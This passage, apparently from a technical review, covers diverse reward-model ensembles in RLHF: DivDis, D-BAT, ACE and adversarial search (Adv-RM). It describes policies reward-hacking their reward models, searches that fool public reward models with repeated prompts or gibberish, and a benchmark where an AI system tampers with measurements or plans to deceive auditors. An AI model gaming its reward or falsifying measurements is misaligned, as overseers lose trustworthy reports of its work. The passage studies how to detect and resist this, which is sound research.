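The diversity term did not change the smaller model's accuracy and raised the larger one's by one percentage point. That gain may be due to chance, since the standard error of an accuracy near 0.7 is about one point with 2,000 test pairs, and Zhai and colleagues list no error bars. They also report that the larger model's calibration error was 0.485 with the term and 0.496 without it. Both figures are strangely high, because a model that gave every pair a 50% probability and was right 70% of the time would have a calibration error of only 0.2. The figures probably depend on how the pairs were grouped and the scores rescaled.

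During reinforcement learning, disagreement in the plain LoRA ensemble grew quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, which made it hard to tell good responses from those of an over-optimized policy at a KL divergence of 50 to 100. With the diversity term, disagreement rose more gradually over the whole range, as it must for a disagreement penalty to keep increasing as the policy drifts. However, each ensemble was used to train a different policy and measured on that policy's responses, so some of the difference may come from the responses. Scoring one set of responses with both ensembles would settle this.

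Diversity alone did not prevent reward hacking. When a policy was optimized for the diverse ensemble's mean score, its gold score still fell sharply late in training. Subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation removed the problem in the summary task, over four random seeds. The complete method also beat ordinary RLHF by a wide margin on both tasks, though the gold model for dialogue was smaller than the reward models it was used to check (3 billion parameters versus 7 billion).

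None of the main policy runs combined the penalty with a plain LoRA ensemble, so they don't show whether the diversity term improves the final policy or the penalty accounts for all of the improvement. The diversity term also slows training, because it requires recalculating the singular values of every stacked matrix as the weights change.

### Different weights, same behavior

The diversity term depends only on the directions that the adapters read, and two very different directions can carry the same information. Suppose that one feature of a response follows its word count and another follows its sentence count. These features have values of 3.0 and 2.8 for a padded answer, and 0.2 and 0.3 for a concise one. One adapter reads (1, 0), the other reads (0, 1), and each adds the value it reads to the score. The ratio is 1.41, the highest possible for two unit rows, yet both members reward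 length by almost the same amount.

The term can also miss a large disagreement. Suppose both adapters read (1, 0), but one has B = 1 and the other has B = −1. They score the padded answer 3.0 and −3.0, so they disagree strongly about length. The ratio is still 1, its lowest possible value, because the term ignores B and treats the two members as identical.

Training can raise the ratio without changing the adapter's output. If one row of A is half as long as the others, training can double that row and halve the matching column of B, which leaves the product BA unchanged. For two perpendicular rows of lengths 1 and 0.5, this raises the ratio from 1.34 to 1.41.

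In a real network, adapters that read different directions will often behave somewhat differently, and the smoother rise in disagreement suggests that those in UP-RLHF did. But because annotators favor longer responses, training pushes every adapter to use some feature that tracks length, and a large language model probably has many such features. A developer who wants members to behave differently has to measure or reward differences in their predictions.

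### Pushing predictions apart

The classic method for this is negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao introduced in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). It trains several networks to predict a number y and penalizes each network for erring in the same direction as the others. With fₘ for the prediction of member m and f̄ for the ensemble's mean, the penalty is

(fₘ − f̄) × (the sum of the other members' deviations from f̄)

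All the deviations sum to zero, so the second factor equals −(fₘ − f̄). As *Stochastic Configuration Networks Ensemble for Large-Scale Data Analytics* (2017) shows, each member's loss then becomes

½(fₘ − y)² − ½γ(fₘ − f̄)²

The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards distance from the mean, and γ, between 0 and 1, balances the two.

Suppose y is 1 and two members both predict 1. If their predictions change to 1 + δ and 1 − δ, the mean stays correct and each member's loss rises by ½(1 − γ)δ². At γ = 0.9, this increase is a tenth of what it would be without the diversity term. At γ = 1, the loss doesn't change for any δ, and above 1 it falls without limit as the predictions spread apart.

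Negative correlation learning has worked well in regression (predicting numbers). *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) reports that the method sometimes clearly outperformed bagging and boosting, and *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning* (2019) extended it to deep networks. Reward models that learn from numerical ratings, such as toxicity scores, could use the same loss.

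### Members that collude

At γ = 1, negative correlation learning trains the ensemble's mean directly and ignores the accuracy of individual members. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé et al., 2023) compared this joint training with training each member independently. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, an ensemble of five networks of one type reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly. Independent training also gave higher accuracy with each of the other seven network designs tested.

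They traced the failure to what they call learner collusion, in which members shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the mean, creating disagreement that contains no information. On four regression datasets, constant offsets generally accounted for about half of the disagreement under joint training. Leaving out a few members at test time also made the predictions much worse, because the remaining members' shifts no longer cancelled out. Both problems appeared mostly as γ approached 1.

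UP-RLHF's preference likelihood uses the members' mean score, so it can stay the same even when some members rank a pair wrongly. Suppose three members each prefer the better response by 1 point, giving a mean gap of 1. If their gaps are instead 5, −1 and −1, the mean gap and the likelihood are unchanged, but two of the three members now prefer the worse response. Linear heads on a shared trunk have a related problem under this objective, because they all receive the same gradient and so the differences between them never improve on their random starting values.

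Zhai and colleagues report accuracies only for whole ensembles, which would hide this kind of collusion. A developer can easily check for it by testing each member alone on held-out pairs, and can mostly avoid it by calculating the preference loss for each member separately and then averaging the losses.

### When forced diversity harms a reward model

Negative correlation learning needs care with preference pairs, which have no numerical target. An obvious adaptation is to calculate the Bradley-Terry loss on each member's score gap g and subtract γ times the squared distance between g and the ensemble's mean gap. For any positive γ, members can lower this total loss without limit by moving their gaps far enough apart, because the Bradley-Terry loss of a wrong answer grows only in proportion to the gap, while the subtracted term grows with the square of the distance from the mean.

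The members also move apart first on the wrong pairs, the ones they already rank correctly and confidently. Suppose two members have the same reward gap g between the right and wrong responses, and one gap rises by δ while the other falls by δ. For small δ, this raises their average Bradley-Terry loss by about 0.125δ² if both are undecided (g = 0), but by only 0.009δ² if both are 98% sure of the right response (g = 4). A diversity reward of 0.05δ² is therefore too weak to separate the undecided members but strong enough to separate the confident ones. The total loss for the confident members is still falling when δ passes 4 and one of them begins to prefer the wrong response.

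Abe and colleagues found much the same pattern of harm in large image classifiers. Their diversity terms made 61% of 134 large-network ensembles worse but improved 73% of 86 small-network ones. The terms caused the most disagreement on images that an ordinary ensemble would mostly have classified correctly. This is hard to avoid, because a term that made members disagree only where they were wrong would have to detect their errors.

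A diversity term may do less harm to reward models than to classifiers. The damage to classifiers came from confident, correct predictions. The reward models in UP-RLHF were right on only about 70% of test pairs, so they may resemble the small networks, which had more errors for diversity to correct. Abe and colleagues also averaged probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, but reward model scores have no upper limit, so one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. In the same study, large networks trained with a squared-error loss did benefit from a diversity term.

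The harm is most likely when large members have made several passes through a small preference dataset. They may then be confident and correct on most of the training pairs, where the diversity term acts, even if they remain uncertain on new pairs. The harm is also likely when the labels are clear-cut, as in comparisons between correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. The finding does not directly cover UP-RLHF, because Abe and colleagues studied only terms that separate predictions, and UP-RLHF's term separates weights.

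For someone who still wants to push predictions apart on labeled pairs, a blend is safer than the squared distance. Jeffares and colleagues use

(1 − γ) × (average loss of the members) + γ × (loss of the mean)

which cannot fall below zero for γ up to 1. Values well below 1 should keep collusion small. Even so, each labeled pair has a preferred response, and if members disagree about which one it is, some of them contradict the label. Apart from catching wrong labels, the only disagreement that costs nothing here is about the size of the gap. The responses that a policy will exploit are mostly absent from these pairs anyway, which is why other methods reward disagreement on unlabeled responses instead.

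## Rewarding disagreement on unlabeled responses

Members can disagree about an unlabeled pair without contradicting any label. Developers can therefore train the members to fit the existing labels and reward them for disagreeing on new responses from the policy, which are easy to generate.

Rewarding disagreement on unlabeled responses is most useful when several rules fit the labels equally well. Suppose the correct answer is also the longer one in every labeled comparison. A member that favors length and one that favors correctness will make the same predictions on the labeled data. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature, here probably length, and members that differ only in their random seeds will mostly learn the same one. But the two rules give opposite preferences on an unlabeled pair in which the longer answer is wrong. If training rewards members for disagreeing on such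 pairs, they can't all rely on length.

### The DivDis loss

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) turns this idea into a method called DivDis. Its running example is a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier could learn to recognize either the animal or the background, and only an image such as a cow in the desert would show which.

DivDis trains one trunk with several heads, using a loss with three parts. The first is the ordinary classification loss on labeled data, calculated for each head separately. The second part uses unlabeled data. With ŷᵢ for the prediction of head i, it is

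L_MI(i, j) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) · p(ŷⱼ) )

The mutual information between two heads' predictions measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. It compares how often each combination of predictions occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent. If they are independent, the mutual information is zero.

A head could make this term zero by answering "camel" for every unlabeled photograph, since a constant answer reveals nothing. The third part, a regularizer, discourages such one-sided predictions:

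L_reg(i) = KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

Here p(y) is the share of each class that the developer expects in the unlabeled data, often the same as in the labeled data. The total loss is

Σᵢ L_label(i) + λ₁ · Σ L_MI(i, j) + λ₂ · Σᵢ L_reg(i)

where the middle sum covers all pairs of heads, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two added terms. A training step takes roughly twice the usual time and memory, because the network processes an unlabeled batch alongside each labeled one.

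A head can satisfy the regularizer without learning anything new. Lee and colleagues' code calculates mutual information from the heads' probabilities, not their final choices, so a head that gives both classes 50% on every unlabeled input is balanced and independent of all the others.

### Independent heads and opposite heads

D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed at about the same time, trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally. The second then minimizes

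labeled loss + α · average of −log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to class 0, and the average is over unlabeled inputs. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the two networks would pick different classes if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Later networks are compared with all the earlier ones. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training the networks simultaneously, but this was unstable and could lose the simplest solution, which is sometimes the right one.

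The two methods treat opposite predictions very differently. Suppose two heads each choose class 0 for half of the unlabeled inputs and class 1 for the rest.

| The two heads' choices | Mutual information (nats) | D-BAT term if both heads are 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.693 | 3.92 |
| Independent | 0 | 1.97 |
| Always opposite | 0.693 | 0.02 |

Identical heads produce only the combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1), each half of the time. Independent heads would produce each of these a quarter of the time, so the mutual information is

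½ · ln(½ / ¼) + ½ · ln(½ / ¼) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

Opposite heads produce only (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the calculation gives the same result as for copies. DivDis therefore penalizes both equally, whereas D-BAT's loss favors opposite heads most.

Lee and colleagues chose independence because a head and its exact opposite use the same feature. If one head prefers the longer response and another prefers the shorter, both are measuring length rather than correctness.

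Both members have to prefer the longer answer on the labeled pairs, but one can still prefer shorter answers elsewhere if it can tell the two sets apart. For example, the policy's new responses might open with a phrase that is absent from the older, labeled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature. They found that larger networks needed a smaller α, which they attribute partly to such shortcuts. Their values of α ranged from 1 down to 0.000001. Reward models are much larger than these image networks, so the problem could easily be worse for them.

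Opposite predictions are the right target when the competing rules conflict on every unlabeled input. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which two features always match in the labeled data and always conflict in the unlabeled data. If the first network uses one feature, the second minimizes the D-BAT loss by using the other.

### Adapting DivDis to preference pairs

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on classifiers, so the version below is an adaptation. For two responses A and B to a prompt x, member i prefers A with probability

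pᵢ = σ(rᵢ(x, A) − rᵢ(x, B))

Any constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined cancels out here. The labeled part of the loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for each member.

The unlabeled part becomes simpler than in the original. Which response is called A is arbitrary, so the developer can count every pair in both orders. Each member then prefers A exactly half of the time, and the regularizer is no longer needed. The mutual information depends only on the members' average agreement:

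a = average of pᵢ · pⱼ + (1 − pᵢ) · (1 − pⱼ)

L_MI(i, j) = ln 2 + a · ln a + (1 − a) · ln(1 − a)

This is zero when the members agree on half of the unlabeled pairs and rises to 0.693 when they agree on all or none of them.

Suppose each member calculates the score gap between A and B as

w₁ · (length) + w₂ · (correctness)

where length is +1 if A is longer and −1 if it is shorter, and correctness is +1 if only A is correct and −1 if only B is. In every labeled pair, the preferred answer is both longer and correct. In the unlabeled pairs, the longer answer is correct half of the time and wrong half of the time.

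| Training | Weights of the two members (w₁, w₂) | Loss on labeled pairs | Agreement on unlabeled pairs | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | (3, 1) and (3, 1) | 0.018 | 88% | 0.32 |
| Adapted DivDis loss | (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 0.018 | 50% | 0 |

The labeled loss is the same in both rows because each member's weights add up to 4. When the members differ only in their seeds, both score a long wrong answer higher than a short correct one. With the adapted loss, one member still does, but the other scores the correct answer higher. To balance the data by length, a developer has to suspect in advance that length is a problem, while this method needs only unlabeled pairs in which the longer answer is not the correct one.

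The members may still disagree without any of them learning correctness. If the preferred answers also always contain section headings, one member could learn length and the other headings. Lee and colleagues tested a similar problem with images made of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in the labeled data. They then measured how well the best of four heads had learned each feature. Accuracy was 99.4% for handwritten digits, 75.1% for house numbers and 66.1% for clothes, but only 53.4% for photographs of objects, where chance was 50% and the upper bound was 68.7%. Correctness is usually harder to recognize than length or format, so the members could fail to learn it in the same way.

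### Choosing a member with a few labels

After training, a DivDis user keeps only one head. To choose it, the user labels the unlabeled inputs on which the heads' predictions differ most, then picks the head that gets the most of them right. Labeling inputs on which the heads agree would not show which head is better. In a task that paired digits with vehicles, one label was enough to find the better head, whereas Lee and colleagues needed about 32 when they picked the inputs at random.

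Preference labels are noisier. If each label is right 70% of the time and the correctness member is right on every disputed pair, a single label selects that member 70% of the time, and a majority of 15 labels selects it about 95% of the time. These figures assume that annotators make random mistakes, but the disputed pairs in the example all have a long wrong answer and a short correct one, and hurried annotators may consistently favor the long one. With so few pairs to label, a developer can afford experts or careful fact-checking.

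The developer should also check what the most disputed responses have in common. Afrin and Shihab, who propose using disagreement among judges to select prompts for further policy training, warn that the responses with the most disagreement may simply be longer, or more likely to be cut off by a length limit. Rewarding disagreement on unlabeled responses has the same weakness.

For reward modeling, it isn't obvious that the developer should keep only one member. The next table shows the scores of the two members trained with the adapted loss, with zero as the midpoint.

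| Response | Length member | Correctness member | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long and wrong | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Short and correct | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Short and wrong | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The members disagree about the long wrong answer, as they should, but they disagree just as much about the short correct one. A policy trained on the minimum would learn to give correct but needlessly long answers. Keeping only the correctness member avoids this, but leaves no other member to reveal its errors. A reasonable compromise would be to train perhaps eight members, use the labels to find and drop those that follow a shortcut, and keep the rest as the ensemble.

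### Results from classifiers

All results in the original DivDis and D-BAT papers come from classifiers, mostly of images. No experiment in either paper trained a reward model or optimized a policy.

The best-known test uses Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. Lee and colleagues removed every mismatched image from the labeled data, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and DivDis reached 82.4%. Using labels to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came from training DivDis's heads to differ.

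With 4 labels from the new distribution, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128. One added the labeled images to the training data, and the other retrained only the network's last layer on them.

Lee and colleagues also tested text, which is closer to reward modeling. The task, also used in Kohli's test of nine judges, was to classify how two sentences relate. In the labeled data, a model could identify the contradictions from words such as "never" and "nothing". Worst-group accuracy was 71.5% for DivDis and 22.8% for an ordinary network.

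The gains were smaller with a naturally occurring shortcut. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. For patients without a drain, the chance that the classifier ranked a sick patient above a healthy one rose from about 72% to 74%.

DivDis can also perform worse than simpler methods when the labeled data contains counterexamples to the shortcut. On a hair-color task with celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, versus 81.1% for a method that gives extra weight to training examples the network first got wrong. Preference datasets usually contain many such counterexamples, so a developer should probably try balancing or reweighting the labeled data before using DivDis.

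Pagliardini and colleagues report ordinary test accuracy for D-BAT, so their Waterbirds result is not comparable with the worst-group figures above. In the first three tasks in the table, the shortcut predicted the training labels perfectly but was useless at test time.

| Task | Ordinary network | Better of two D-BAT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with matching colors | 12.3% | 90.2% |
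| Clothes paired with digits | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Vehicles paired with digits | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Tumors in tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Household objects | 50.4% | 51.1% |

In these runs, the unlabeled images came from the test distribution, and labeled validation images determined which network was better. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that both methods depend heavily on the choice of unlabeled data. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) report in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* that training for disagreement on supplied unfamiliar inputs also takes a lot of computation.

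Pagliardini and colleagues ran another experiment that is more relevant to penalizing disagreement. They trained ensembles of four models on five classes of images, used five other classes as the unlabeled data, and tested the ensembles on images from a different dataset. The ordinary ensemble often gave its answer a probability above 0.9, even though its training data contained no such objects. Most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities were below 0.7, and its accuracy on familiar classes was only slightly lower (91.2% versus 92%). The added disagreement therefore carried over to unfamiliar images that were not used in training. A reward model ensemble would also need its disagreement to carry over to unfamiliar responses.

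### Disagreeing on only some of the responses

The adapted DivDis loss pushes members to agree on exactly half of the unlabeled pairs. This suited the earlier example because length and correctness conflicted in half of its unlabeled pairs. If they conflict in only 10%, an ideal length member and an ideal correctness member agree on the other 90%, and their mutual information is 0.37. The loss then pushes them to disagree on many more pairs, including ones that both judge correctly.

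Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Ideal members reach the lowest possible DivDis penalty only if their predictions are independent on the unlabeled data, and the lowest D-BAT penalty only if they disagree on all of it. The paper's own method, ACE, needs only a lower bound on the mix rate, which is the share of unlabeled inputs on which the competing rules conflict.

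1. For each unlabeled input, calculate the probability that member 1 chooses class 0 and member 2 chooses class 1, and the probability of the reverse.
2. Select the inputs on which each of these two outcomes is most likely. With a lower bound of 10% and a batch of 64, this means three inputs for each outcome.
3. Train the members towards those outcomes as if they were labels, and leave the rest of the batch alone.
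4. Repeat with new batches, gradually raising the selected share from zero to the lower bound.

ACE strengthens disagreements that have already begun to appear. It also closes the loophole of answering 50% to everything, because it trains members towards definite answers. When each preference pair is counted in both orders, the two outcomes are mirror images and occur equally often.

Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1 on six image and text datasets. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the proofs suggest. ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1. ACE with a lower bound of 0.5 was the best method at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. The version of Waterbirds without mismatched labeled images normally has a mix rate of 0.5, so DivDis scored its 82.4% at a mix rate that suits it well.

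They also used the original Waterbirds, in which the background doesn't match the type of bird in about 5% of the labeled images. For the results in the next table, one member should learn to recognize the bird and the other the background.

| Method | Bird, average accuracy | Bird, worst group | Background, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
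| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

The better version of ACE recognized birds about as well as DivDis, given the variation between runs, but it separated the background much more cleanly. D-BAT's poor result may come from its settings. Pagliardini and colleagues had reported 88.7% on Waterbirds with α set to 0.0001, while Daniels and colleagues appear to have used 0.15.

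The lower bound matters, but a developer will rarely know the true mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't sharply raise the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderate one on realistic ones, but the researchers used the true answers to decide how large a rise to allow. ACE also shares a weakness with the older methods, since its members can still disagree based on unrelated features as long as they fit the labels.

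### Detecting tampered measurements

In measurement tampering, an AI system makes the measurements of its work look good without achieving the intended outcome, for instance by altering the tests its code is supposed to pass. This is closely related to reward hacking. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for studying how to detect it.

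One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a robber may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In some programs the diamond is gone but all three measurements look normal, perhaps because one line changed the description and another left a hard rock in the vault. Roger and colleagues call these cases fake positives. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always accurate, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives. A second dataset contains stories in which an AI system has to reach a profit target and sometimes plans to deceive the auditors instead.

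Daniels and colleagues tested DivDis and ACE on these two datasets, using language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. They used the trusted examples as labeled data and the untrusted ones as unlabeled data. The rules "the measurements look good" and "the outcome is good" fit the trusted examples equally well and differ only on the fake positives.

Here the two rules can conflict only when the measurements look good and the outcome is bad, because a good outcome also produces good measurements. Daniels and colleagues trained ACE for that one kind of disagreement, so they needed no extra labels to tell which member had learned which rule. A similar approach might work for reward models. The developer could pair each new response with one from the starting policy, then train a second member to prefer the starting policy's response in a small share of the pairs where the first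 member prefers the new one. The second member would then lower the scores of responses that might be exploits, but it could just as easily lower the scores of real improvements.

The score in these tests is the chance that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. The best method, which also used the pattern of the separate measurements, scored 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the programs and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines, but by less. ACE's lower bound of 0.1 in these tests fitted the data unusually well, because about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives.

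These detectors were classifiers too, and Roger and colleagues created the tampering themselves instead of training an AI system to do it. *CoinRun* (2023) applied ACE to reinforcement learning in a test of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong elsewhere. The paper calls success in one test environment "a good start". Training a policy against an ensemble of reward models is harder because the policy's responses keep changing as it is trained toward higher scores, so members that learned to disagree usefully about earlier responses may all overrate later ones.

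## Choosing the responses on which members should differ

When training rewards members for disagreeing on unlabeled responses, those responses determine which differences the members learn. Suppose again that the longer answer is the correct one in every labeled pair. If this is also true of every unlabeled pair, a member that follows length and a member that follows correctness agree everywhere, so splitting over length and correctness earns no reward. The members will instead split over something that varies in those pairs, such as tone. Lee and colleagues describe the unlabeled data in their method, DivDis, as specifying which differences between models matter most. A developer who wants members to split over a flaw therefore needs unlabeled pairs in which the flawed response scores well for the wrong reason, such as its length.

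### What happens when the unlabeled data change

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect for DivDis, which makes members' predictions independent, and for D-BAT, which makes them opposite. Each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a car or truck. In the labeled images, 0s always came with cars and 1s with trucks. The networks then had to recognize the vehicle in test images with random digits. The researchers varied the mix rate, the share of unlabeled images in which digit and vehicle conflicted.

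D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, as in Daniels and colleagues' later tests. Moving away from these values lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Both methods did no better than chance near a mix rate of zero. Changing the strength of the diversity term or training more members did not make up for a badly matched set.

The exact mix rate mattered less on celebrity photographs, where the networks had to recognize hair color and gender was the shortcut.

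| Mix rate of the unlabeled photographs | D-BAT | DivDis, training members one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Raising the mix rate from 0.5 to 1 changed accuracy by less than two points, while having no conflicts lowered accuracy by at least eight. This suggests that a developer's first priority is to get some conflicts into the set. However, the table has no mix rates between 0 and 0.5, where many real exploits probably fall.

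Results also depended on the pretrained model. On Waterbirds and on a set of household objects, replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both tasks, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which would work. Adding members did not recover the lost accuracy. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, the best D-BAT member had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether there were two members or five.

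Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little. For 1,024 unlabeled inputs, there are 2,047 sets of predictions such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none is right on more than half. A flexible enough network could produce any of these sets and still fit the labeled data. Members that disagree will therefore learn to predict correctness only if the pretrained model makes it fairly easy to learn.

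The best unlabeled data can depend on the network. Benoit and colleagues took two network designs that favored different shortcuts and built two unlabeled sets, each always contradicting one design's shortcut. With D-BAT, the simpler network reached 89.2% on the set that contradicted its own shortcut and 55.4% on the other. The second network, a ResNet-18, reached 77.0% and 56.7%, respectively. If reward models behave similarly, responses that exploit someone else's reward model may be of little use, and it is better to collect responses that exploit the base model the members will start from.

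### Members that recognize the dataset

If the set is badly chosen, members can also disagree merely by recognizing which dataset an input comes from, a limitation of D-BAT that Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge. Removing obvious differences in format helps, but a language model can recognize a source in many other ways. A few hundred labeled pairs from the new source are a better safeguard, because a member that reverses its rule on that source will get many of them wrong.

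The unlabeled data can differ from the responses that the ensemble will later score, but this can shrink the benefit. In Pagliardini and colleagues' version of the task with digits and vehicles, the better D-BAT network's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0%, not far above chance, when the unlabeled images contained frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks.

### Four sources of responses

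Developers can sample from the starting policy, keep best-of-n winners, save checkpoints from a trial run of reinforcement learning, or search for responses that score high but divide the members.

| Source | Exploits it can reveal | Exploits it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Common flaws, such as padding | Anything this policy seldom writes |
| Best-of-n winners | Uncommon flaws that the reward model scores highly | Flaws too rare to appear among the n samples |
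| Trial run checkpoints | Habits that build up over many training steps | Exploits that this particular run did not find |
| Search for disputes | Severe errors of one member, however rare | Errors that all members share |

Suppose a flaw appears in 1 of every 1,000 responses from the starting policy, and the reward model always ranks a flawed response first. One sample for each of 2,000 prompts will contain about two flawed responses. If the reward model instead picks the best of 64 samples for each prompt, the chance that at least one of the 64 has the flaw is 1 − 0.999^64, or 6.2%, so about 124 of the 2,000 selected responses will be flawed. If the flaw appears in only one response in a million, the selected responses will probably contain none.

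Selecting the highest-scoring responses under each member, as well as under the ensemble, is useful because a member's errors are most likely to be found among the responses it scores highest. The other members can then score those responses.

Trial runs produce responses that sampling does not, because training makes rare habits common, as it did with lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiments. Responses from the middle of a run are often more useful than those from the end, because once a policy puts every answer in a list, its responses no longer provide comparisons between answers with and without lists. The developer could pair the late responses with ones from the starting policy, but members might then learn to tell the two policies apart instead of recognizing the flaw.

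In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared three of these sources. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models with different seeds on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on samples from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses from their search. Among the search responses, those with high disagreement were therefore usually low quality.

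They also trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Its responses fooled the reward model on only 7.6% of test prompts, compared with 100% for the search. Many of the policy's responses were good and had only small quirks, such as too much formatting. This is a reason to use search to find severe errors, but the small quirks are what an ordinary policy learned in this experiment. A mixture of sources is safer, because a set of only searched responses could teach members to disagree about text that no ordinary policy would write.

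### Searching for responses that members dispute

The search in Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues' method, is itself a reinforcement learning run. A policy tries to fool a target reward model R₁ without fooling a second one, R₂, and its reward is

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

T(x) is the target model's average score for the starting policy's responses to the prompt, and C ensures that the second case always gives a lower reward. The policy therefore gains nothing by lowering R₂ until its response gets an above-average score from R₁.

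The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so the search favoured a low R₂ far more strongly than a high R₁. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are 5 and 3 for one response, and 1 and −1 for another. The gap is 2 in both cases, but both models rate the first response as good. With λ = 10, R₁ − λR₂ is −25 for the first response and 11 for the second, so the search moves towards responses that R₂ rates as bad. The success rate on a strict test fell from 93% to 16% with equal weights, and to zero without the threshold T(x).

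Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large public reward models. The target model preferred the response found by the search, but human judges confirmed that it was worse, in 100% of comparisons for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to some long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to some responses without punctuation.

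Adv-RM uses these responses to retrain the reward model without new human labels. It keeps searched responses with unusually high disagreement, pairs each with an above-average response from the starting policy, and labels the starting policy's response as the better one. Adding about 1,000 such pairs to the training data worked best. Adding more made the final policy worse, probably because the searched responses were too similar.

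After two rounds of search and retraining, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the new reward model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. In the tests with a gold model, they matched or beat policies trained with an ensemble's mean or with a penalty on its standard deviation. Their peak quality was only slightly higher than with ordinary RLHF, so the main benefit was resistance to reward hacking. The process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF.

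*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar benefits for policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters. With adversarially trained reward models, the policies tended to stay closer to their starting point, and an AI judge preferred their responses. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly improve the results further, and it made the reward model worse on held-out preference data.

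The automatic labels in Adv-RM are a weak point: in about one in six comparisons for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, human judges did not find the response produced by the search worse. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses a search only to propose pairs for people to label. One policy writes a response meant to keep disagreement low. Another reads that response and writes an alternative meant to make the members' preferences vary as much as possible. Because the first policy keeps changing, the second can't rely on weaknesses in one fixed set of responses.

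A pair becomes a candidate for labeling if the ensemble's members disagree about it unusually strongly compared with pairs from the untrained policies. In small experiments that used a synthetic judge in place of people, Formenti and colleagues found that the trained policies produced more pairs on new prompts that both passed this threshold and were ranked incorrectly by the ensemble's average. The second condition matters because members can disagree strongly about a pair that their average already ranks correctly.

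### Why the search misses shared errors

A search guided by disagreement uses only the members' scores, which cannot reveal a shared error, as Afrin and Shihab prove. The search even moves away from responses on which the members share an error. Under Adv-RM's reward with λ = 10, a bad response that both models score 2 gets a reward of −18, while one that they score 2 and −1 gets 12. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss responses that all the reward models overrate. Their search stopped succeeding after two rounds, which showed that it could no longer find severe disagreements, but many shared errors may have remained.

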